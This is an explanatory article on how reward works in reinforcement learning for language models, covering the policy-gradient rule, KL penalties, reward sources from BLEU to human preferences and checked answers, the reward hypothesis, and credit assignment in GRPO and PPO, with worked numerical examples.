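# Reward in reinforcement learning for language models: what it means, when it is given, and who or what supplies it

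## How a language model is trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward for how the action turned out, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. For a language model, the action is writing text, such as a reply to a question. A person or a program scores the reply, and a training algorithm uses the score to make similar replies more or less likely. Developers of chatbots, and of models that solve mathematics problems or write software, use some version of this after the model has learned language from existing text.

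### Tokens, prompts and outputs

A language model works with tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries. The model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next in a text. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a maximum length. The starting text is called the prompt, and everything the model writes in reply, including any written reasoning, is called the output.

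The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an output with probability 0.36. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Here the policy is the language model, which gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches the other textbook terms to text: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete output. Text is simpler than most settings for reinforcement learning in that the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the only randomness is in how the policy chooses tokens. A robot that moves its arm, by contrast, cannot be sure where the arm will end up.

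### Learning from examples, learning from scores

Developers first train a language model on text that already exists. Pretraining uses a huge and mixed collection of it; supervised fine-tuning then uses pairs of a prompt and a good reply. Both raise the log-probability of each next token in the example text. For a prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the quantity to maximise is

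$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The model writes nothing during this training. At every position the input is the correct text up to that point.

During training on examples, a model always continues from the example text. In use, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes, so errors accumulate. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. This training also scores one token at a time, although readers judge the whole text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) adds that the examples contain only correct translations, so the model isn't taught that a nearly correct translation is better than nonsense.

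Training by reward removes all three problems, but it gives the model less information to learn from. The model writes its own attempts and receives only a number for how good each one was, without being shown a better version. A model that starts from random parameters will almost never write anything worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get training from such a start to converge in a reasonable time. They estimated that an untrained model effectively chooses among about 10,000 words at each step, while a model trained on examples chooses among about 50. They therefore started with the example-trained model and applied the reward at first only to the last two or three words of each sentence, then to longer and longer stretches. This gradual schedule is now mainly of historical interest, but models are still usually trained on existing text first and on reward afterwards.

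### The policy-gradient rule

The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the reward of each possible output weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

To improve $J$, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest. The reward $r$ may be a person's verdict or the result of running a program, and neither has a derivative. The way round this is the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which gives

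$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The model writes an output, and the training algorithm finds the change in the parameters that would make this output more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward. The average of these products over many outputs is the gradient. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and most reinforcement learning algorithms now used for language models are refinements of it. The method differentiates only the policy, not the reward, so anything that returns a number can serve as the reward. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes this as the main advantage of the approach. Because the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,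 a single reward for the whole output scales the update for every token in it, including tokens that contributed nothing to the reward.

A small example shows the rule at work. Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs. Output A has probability 0.6 and reward 0; output B has probability 0.4 and reward 1. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The model does not hold these probabilities directly. It computes a raw score for each output, called a logit, and turns the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$ into probabilities by

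$$\pi_B = \frac{e^{z_B}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

and likewise for A. (A real model has logits for tokens; giving each output its own logit keeps the arithmetic short.) Raising $z_B$ by a small amount raises $\log \pi_B$ by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 times that amount, and raising $z_A$ lowers it by 0.6 times. Output A earns nothing and drops out of the sum. What remains is the probability of B times its reward times these slopes: 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = +0.24 for $z_B$ and −0.24 for $z_A$. One step of size 1 in that direction lifts the probability of B from 0.40 to about 0.52.

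A real prompt has too many possible outputs to list, so the algorithm works from a sample. In the example, sampling A changes nothing and sampling B raises $z_B$ by 0.6. The average change is 0.24, but single updates vary widely. Most methods therefore first subtract an estimate of the expected reward from the reward. Subtracting 0.4 makes the change in $z_B$ 0.16 when A is sampled and 0.36 when B is sampled, and the average is still 0.24.

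### The KL penalty

Rewards tend to measure only part of what developers want. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. A reward for cheerfulness contains nothing about making sense, and they expected a model that maximised it without limit to write incoherent text. They therefore trained on a modified reward:

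$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $r$ is the original reward. The policy in training is $\pi$, and $\rho$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The fraction is the output's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\rho$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\rho$, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is why the term is called a KL penalty.

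In the example above, the probability of B has risen from 0.40 to 0.52. The natural logarithm of 0.52/0.40 is 0.26, so with $\beta$ = 0.1 the reward for B drops from 1 to about 0.97, while the reward for A, which has become less likely, rises by about 0.02. The value of $\beta$ determines the final policy. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes B, but with one, the gap between the two logits grows by exactly $1/\beta$ and then stops. The probability of B settles at 0.64 when $\beta$ = 1 and above 0.999 when $\beta$ = 0.1.

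Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty besides coherence. It keeps some variety in what the model writes, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which their reward, which came from a neural network, could be trusted. The second reason is weaker when a program checks the answer, since a correct sum stays correct however far the policy has moved. That may be part of why the penalty has become less common. Lambert, a researcher who has built several open models, reports in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that many training runs for mathematical and similar reasoning now use no penalty.

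### Where the reward has come from

The first rewards for neural text generation, from about 2015 to 2017, were counts of words shared with a human-written reference. BLEU, already used in translation research, measures what share of the short word sequences in an output also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2, a variant of the ROUGE score for summaries, measures what share of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. Ranzato and colleagues used both as rewards. Compared with training on examples alone, this raised ROUGE-2 for summaries from 13.01 to 16.22 and BLEU for German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73. But the gains were specific to the score used as the reward. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered the BLEU of the summaries from 8.16 to 5.80, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.32.

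Such gains did not necessarily mean better text. Google's researchers used a variant called GLEU, which suits single sentences. It collects every run of one to four tokens in the output and in the reference, counts the matches, divides that count by the number of runs in each text, and takes the smaller result. If the reference is "the ferry leaves at nine tomorrow" and each word is one token, it has 18 runs. The output "the ferry leaves at ten tomorrow" shares 11 of them and scores 0.61. The output "tomorrow the boat departs at nine" shares 5 and scores 0.28. The first output gives the wrong time but earns more than twice the reward of the second, which is correct.

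In Google's English–French test, training on this reward raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average rating from bilingual readers, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* notes that the lack of improvement in ratings may be due to the small sample of 500 sentences and the small BLEU gain. The ratings showed neither harm nor a clear benefit, so Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) instead used BLEURT, a neural network that scores translations, as the reward. BLEU for German–English fell from 30.21 to 28.94, but human judges found that the translations left out less of the meaning. Work on word-overlap rewards continues. *TensorBLEU* (2025) offers a fast way to compute BLEU during training and attributes the method's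 limited spread to slow computation, though Google's ratings suggest that speed was not the only obstacle.

The alternative was to ask people to rate the outputs. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, already used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but they simulated users' quick ratings by adding noise and skew to an automatic score. Ziegler and colleagues needed rewards for two million outputs in a training run but had only 5,000 to 60,000 human comparisons. They followed a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues had tried on Atari games in 2017. They trained a second neural network on the comparisons to predict which text people prefer, and used its score as the reward. This is what reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, now usually means. With 5,000 comparisons,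 readers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerful tone and 86% for vivid description. OpenAI applied the method to general instructions in InstructGPT in 2022, and then to ChatGPT, which made it famous.

From 2024, automatic checks became a leading source of reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, a short program can return 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in their work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024. They rejected the name "ground truth rewards" because a test can accept many different correct programs where no single true answer exists. Researchers had already rewarded correct answers in 2022 and 2023, but at a smaller scale or with some loss of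 the model's other abilities. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 showed how much the method could achieve, and other developers soon adopted it. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and developers have since devoted a larger share of their computing to this stage.

Developers continued to use preferences alongside checked answers. In the final stage of R1's training, programs checked answers to reasoning problems and preference models scored everything else. Models from 2025 and 2026 mix sources of reward further, and Yang and colleagues list another language model acting as judge as a third source, beside learned models and rules. The order of the training stages also varies. According to Lambert, GLM-5 went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, while the developers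 of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra trained separate specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for each of the other two, and then merged each set into one model. These models all have published technical reports, but the makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not released the full details of theirs.

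## What a reward is for a piece of text

A reward is a function $r$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The prompt matters because the same text can be a good reply to one question and a bad reply to another. "Canberra" should get a high reward as an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and a low one if the question is about New Zealand. The definition does not specify the number's source or units. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the reward was its log odds that a text was positive. In their experiments with human raters, they also gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, to make the raters' task easier.

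### Reward, return, value and advantage

In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) give every token a reward of 0 except the one that ends the text, which receives $r(x,y)$. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so it equals $r(x,y)$ when the only reward comes at the end. The two can differ when intermediate steps also have rewards.

The value at a point in the text is the expected return from there onward under the current policy. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it minus the value just before it. Suppose the first word of a solution commits the policy to one of two methods, and a correct answer earns 1. The policy picks method A with probability 0.4 and then succeeds 80% of the time; it picks method B with probability 0.6 and then succeeds 30% of the time. The value at the prompt is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3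 = 0.5. The first word of A has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and the first word of B has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. An output that starts with A but reaches a wrong answer earns 0, although its first word was a good choice. Values and advantages also change as the policy learns, while the reward for a given text stays the same.

The training loss is the number that the optimiser tries to reduce. For the policy-gradient rule, it is usually $-r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, averaged over sampled outputs, because the slope of this expression gives the right update. The value of this loss is a poor measure of how well the policy performs. It is 0 for a policy that never earns a reward, because $r$ is 0, and also for a policy that always writes the same correct output, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

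An evaluation score measures the trained model without changing it. The same function can serve as both reward and evaluation, but a higher score then shows only that training improved the model on that function. Ziegler and colleagues gave this warning about their own results. Workers from the same company supplied both the training comparisons and the final ratings, so good ratings could not show that the workers were judging what mattered.

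In the standard setup, the reward only scales the change to the model's parameters and is never part of the text the model processes. If a program shows the model an error message so that it can try again, that message is part of the next prompt, not a reward. Whether a model trained this way comes to want reward is a separate question.

### Only differences within a prompt matter

Rewards of 0 and 1 for two outputs have the same expected effect as rewards of 100 and 101. To see why, add a constant $c$ to the reward of every output for a prompt. The extra term in the gradient is

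$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = c\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. In the earlier example, where outputs A and B had probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the expected change in B's logit was 0.24. With rewards of 100 and 101, sampling A changes that logit by −40 and sampling B changes it by +60.6. The average is still 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × 60.6 = 0.24, but the individual updates are much larger.

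Most methods subtract a number, called a baseline, from the reward. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the output whose reward it adjusts. One common choice is the average reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. If four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Subtracting the average of all four gives 0.75 and −0.25 instead. Han and Hu point out that the second version only shrinks the update by a fixed factor, here 3/4, which a larger step size makes up for.

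Since $c$ can be different for every prompt, a reward of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another doesn't mean that the model did better on the first. Human comparisons of outputs for the same prompt can't determine $c$ either. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard preference model, in which the probability that a reader prefers one output to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in that difference, so a reward fitted to such comparisons has no common zero across prompts.

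The spread of rewards within a prompt affects how much that prompt influences training. Multiplying all rewards for one prompt by ten makes its updates ten times larger. Because all prompts share the same parameters, that prompt then has more influence wherever its updates conflict with another prompt's. A prompt whose outputs all earn the same reward contributes nothing on average. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's outputs. Shifting the mean did not change the expected update, but fixing the variance gave the KL coefficient $\beta$ a stable meaning, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

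The constant has to be added once per output, because adding 1 for every token would favour long texts. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 1999 result about which additions to single steps leave the best policy unchanged. One can choose any quantity $\Phi$ that depends on the text so far and add to each token's reward the change in $\Phi$ that the token causes. The additions for an output then sum to $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the prompt. If $\Phi$ is 0 for all finished texts, every output to a given prompt gets the same total addition, so the best policy stays the same.

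The proof also assumes that the outputs come from the policy being updated. Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities. The usual correction multiplies each update by the output's probability under the training policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Some of these ratios are huge, so developers cap them, but Han and Hu show that with a cap, adding the same constant to every reward changes the average update. Suppose the generating policy produces B with probability 0.2 while the training policy gives it 0.4, a larger gap than in practice. The ratios are 2 for B and 0.75 for A. With a cap of 1.5, rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B change B's logit by +0.18 on average, but rewards of 100 and 101 change it by −5.82, which makes the better output less likely. Subtracting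 the group's average reward removes this dependence on the constant. If every token has its own capped ratio, however, the update generally remains biased unless the algorithm also subtracts the average capped term at each token.

### What one number per text can ask for

Expected reward is the average of the rewards for the possible outputs, weighted by the policy's probability of writing each one. This average cannot exceed the highest reward, so without a KL penalty, no policy has a higher expected reward than one that always writes the same top-scoring output.

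Some goals cannot be stated as a reward for a single text. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer "heads" half the time when asked to flip a coin. If "heads" has the higher reward, the best policy always answers "heads". If the two rewards are equal, a policy that answers "heads" half the time gets the same average reward as one that always answers "heads". The developer could state the goal with a reward for batches of a hundred answers, but that reward would be a function of a hundred texts, not one.

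In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call the result distribution collapse. They list earlier studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue, code and other tasks in which training by reward made text less fluent or less varied. Even a reward that matched human preferences perfectly would not prevent this, because the optimum would still contain only the top-scoring text or texts. They concede that one might want only the best translation or summary, but a spread of outputs shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that sample many solutions and take the most common answer need some variety.

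### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the problem, because an output now earns less as the policy writes it more often. For a starting model $\rho$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\rho) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the penalised objective leaves

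$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

If the starting model writes two outputs equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0, then at $\beta$ = 1 their weights are $0.5e$ and $0.5$, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the first weight is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times the second, so the first output has almost all the probability. The table compares three policies at $\beta$ = 1.

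| Policy | Probability of the better output | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best policy under the penalty | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always the better output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The developer can now use rewards to ask for a fair coin flip, though awkwardly. If the starting model answers "heads" 80% of the time and "tails" otherwise, the reward for "tails" must be higher by $\log 4$, about 1.39, for the best policy at $\beta$ = 1 to give each answer half the time. The developer has to know the starting probabilities to calculate this difference. With the same rewards and $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy answers "tails" almost every time.

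Training may not reach $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their review-based reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training outputs, their policies earned clearly less than the best possible reward at the same KL divergence, and further training closed most of the gap. The penalty may also matter less than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance.

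### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence and then rescales. Korbak and colleagues treat the starting model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. This interpretation is literal when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the starting model writes two texts equally often, and a reader has a 0.9 chance of finding the first inoffensive and a 0.3 chance of finding the second inoffensive. If the rewards are the logarithms of these chances and $\beta$ = 1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.15, and after rescaling, the best policy writes the texts with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The same proportions would remain if the starting model wrote many texts and a reader discarded the ones they found offensive.

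At $\beta$ = 0.1, each chance is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers all had to approve the text, and the first text gets 99.998%. This interpretation requires rewards of 0 or below, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this requirement and leaves the policy unchanged.

For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit is separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants no swearing can define the target as the original model's distribution with every text containing a swear word removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. Training is one way to approximate that target, and generating texts and discarding any that contain swear words is another. A bad result can come from a wrong target or a poor approximation, which require different fixes.

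They go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term leads to collapse, while a method that fits a target distribution without being reinforcement learning gives comparable results. They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in one set of experiments, expected reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

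The argument also applies to less of current practice than it did in 2022, because many training runs for reasoning now use no penalty. When a program gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, and $\beta$ is very small, the optimal model produces almost only correct answers, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model. At $\beta$ = 0, every mixture of correct answers is equally good, so the objective no longer preserves variety among them.

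### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received number. This is known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries, which are random draws from possible histories with known probabilities. A policy's output for a prompt is a lottery over texts. The preference must meet five conditions:

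- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

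The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each complete history can be assigned a number so that the better lottery has the higher average. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, also requires the fifth condition. A whole-output reward depends on the complete text, so the first four are enough for a given prompt.

Preferring a fair coin to always answering "heads" or always answering "tails" violates independence. A fair coin is an even mixture of "heads" and "tails", and always answering "heads" is an even mixture of "heads" and "heads". Both mixtures are half "heads", so under independence, preferring the fair coin means preferring "tails" to "heads". Comparing the fair coin with always answering "tails" gives the opposite preference.

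In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. They also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward.

A reward that scores each word separately cannot enforce consistent spelling. Suppose a text contains two words that have British and American forms, and a developer accepts either spelling as long as it is consistent. If each consistent text earns a total of $M$, the two mixed texts together earn $2M$, because they contain the same four spellings as the two consistent texts. At least one mixed text therefore earns $M$ or more. A reward for the whole output can instead give 1 to consistent texts and 0 to mixed ones. A reward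 for single tokens can do the same if it depends on all the text so far, which is how Rafailov and colleagues define the state.

The same difficulty arises when the developer wants something that involves several prompts. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of a law each ask a model whether the law worked, and the developer accepts "yes" or "no" as long as both get the same answer. Because each reward depends on only one prompt and one output, the calculation for the two spellings applies here too, and some inconsistent policy earns at least as much reward as any consistent one. If the developer knows the true answer, rewarding it solves the problem. Otherwise, the reward has to depend on both outputs.

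### Helpful, true and harmless at once

Developers usually want a reply to be helpful, true and harmless, and a single number has to combine all three. Completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked or judged equal, is already a strong one. A rater may find neither a blunt, honest reply nor a kind, evasive one better, yet not consider them equal, since making one slightly kinder would not settle the choice. The number still ranks the two replies, whether or not anyone had a reason for the order. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that have no such incomparable options and whose parts can be measured on a common scale.

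Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a developer gives 100 points for harmlessness, 10 for truth and 1 for helpfulness. Every harmless reply then scores higher than every harmful one. But a reply may have only some chance of causing harm, as when the effect of medical advice depends on who reads it. A helpful reply with a 0.5% chance of harm loses 0.5 points on average and gains 1, so it scores higher than a safe, unhelpful reply that is equally true. Raising the 100 reduces how much risk a helpful reply can carry and still score higher, but no finite number reduces that risk to zero.

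A reward may also fail to single out the best policy when a developer limits how often something can happen. Suppose a cautious reply has a helpfulness of 0.5 and never does harm, while a bold reply has a helpfulness of 1 and does harm 10% of the time. A developer who wants the most helpfulness with harm in at most 1% of replies should have the model write the bold reply 10% of the time. If the reward is helpfulness minus a fixed penalty for harm, no penalty makes that mixture the only best policy. The best policy is to always write the bold reply if the penalty is below 5 and the cautious one if it is above 5. At exactly 5, every mixture is equally good.

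Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can break both independence and continuity, and they conclude that such goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. The example could also be evidence that the definition is too narrow, since companies and regulators commonly want to limit the rate of harm. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward numbers together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which a single number cannot always do. The policy-gradient rule still multiplies each update by one number, so the developer has to combine the rewards. The penalty for harm can vary during training, rising whenever the measured rate exceeds 1%, but then the same text gets different rewards at different times.

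## One reward for a whole output

A language model's solution to a hard mathematics problem can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and a program that checks the answer returns one number for the whole solution. The training algorithm has to use this number to adjust the probability of each token.

### Two descriptions of the same training

Researchers treat the output either as a single action or as a sequence of actions, one per token. If the whole output is one action that earns $r(x,y)$, the task is a bandit problem. If each token is an action, the task is a Markov decision process, in which the reward is 0 for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which earns $r(x,y)$. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents both as valid views of the same training.

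The expected reward is the same in both:

$$\sum_y \Big(\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\big(0+\cdots+0+r(x,y)\big)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The left side multiplies the probabilities of the token choices and adds up the rewards along the way. The right side treats the whole output as one action. The gradients are also equal, so the two descriptions give the same update when the plain policy-gradient rule is applied once to fresh outputs.

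When an algorithm takes several update steps on the same outputs, the policy in training comes to differ from the one that wrote them. Each update then needs a correcting ratio, the new probability divided by the old, which can be computed for the whole output or for each token. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole output is $1.01^{1000}$, about 21,000, and this one output can dominate the update. The ratio for each token is only 1.01. Han and Hu show that updates using token ratios optimise only an approximation of the expected reward, because the ratios correct for the choice of each token but not for how often the policy reaches the text before it. Lambert describes a compromise called GSPO, which gives the whole output the geometric mean of its token ratios, also 1.01 in this example.

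The token description also allows a separate reward, penalty or value estimate at each position, but researchers disagree about whether that is useful. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that modelling partial outputs is unnecessary when the reward comes only at the end and the next state is known once a token is chosen. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the bandit view ignores the fact that a model writes one token at a time, and does not allow for token-level rewards. The equation above supports the bandit view as long as there is no reliable information about individual tokens.

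### The same credit for every token

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1, treats the output as one action when it assigns credit. The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

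Every token of output $i$ receives $A_i$. Suppose four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on which standard deviation formula a program uses. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ in that formula makes the standard deviation 0.58 and the advantages ±0.87.

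Suppose the first output contains the line "7 × 8 = 54", corrects it later and reaches the right answer. Every token gets +1, including the wrong "54", while a correct step in the second output gets −1. Training can still work because these errors in credit average out over many outputs. If outputs with this mistake end correctly 20% of the time, and the advantages stay at ±1, the mistake receives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. Training therefore makes the mistake less likely in the long run, although one in five of the outputs that contain it makes it more likely.

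Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update for a prompt points from its incorrect outputs towards its correct ones, and that its size is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the size is proportional to the square of that number. For a group of eight outputs with rewards of 0 or 1, this gives:

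| Correct outputs | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Update size | Update size without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A lone correct output gets a large advantage, which grows with the size of the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, so a single output with a reward of 1 among zeros would get an advantage of +7.9. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that such an output may have been right by chance, in which case the algorithm strongly reinforces a lucky guess. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that this reduces the influence of some prompts, including the hardest ones, where a rare success may be the most useful thing to learn from.

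The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each output before it averages over outputs, so it penalizes long wrong outputs less per token. With equal advantages, it penalizes each token in a wrong output of 1,000 tokens only a tenth as strongly as each token in one of 100 tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed length instead.

### A value estimate at every token

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of early RLHF, tries to tell good tokens from bad ones. It trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the value at every point in the text. This network learns from the policy's own outputs, by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the returns that followed. The credit for a token is its reward plus the change in estimated value:

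$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, and $V$ is 0 once the text has ended. Take an output of three tokens. The estimate is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after the first token and 0.3 after the second, and the third token ends the text with a reward of 0. The credits are

- 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for the first token,
- 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 for the second,
- 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for the third.

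The credits for the three tokens add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the network's estimate of 0.5 at the prompt. Each later estimate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The later estimates therefore affect how the credit is divided among the tokens, but not the total. GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative number.

In practice, PPO usually also gives each token a share of the credits that come after it. This method, generalised advantage estimation, uses

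$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.95, the three advantages become −0.45, −0.79 and −0.30, so the first token now counts as bad although the estimate rose after it. At $\lambda$ = 1, each token gets the final reward minus the estimate just before it: −0.5, −0.8 and −0.3. A low $\lambda$ makes the result depend on the accuracy of the value network, and a high one makes it depend on the luck of what followed.

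When credit is multiplied by 0.95 for each token it passes back, the credit at the last token enters the advantage of a token 100 places earlier with a weight of only 0.6%. The outcome then affects early tokens almost entirely through the value estimates. *DeepSeekMath* abandons the value network partly because it is difficult to train one that is accurate at every token when only the last token has a score. The value network also takes up memory and computing time.

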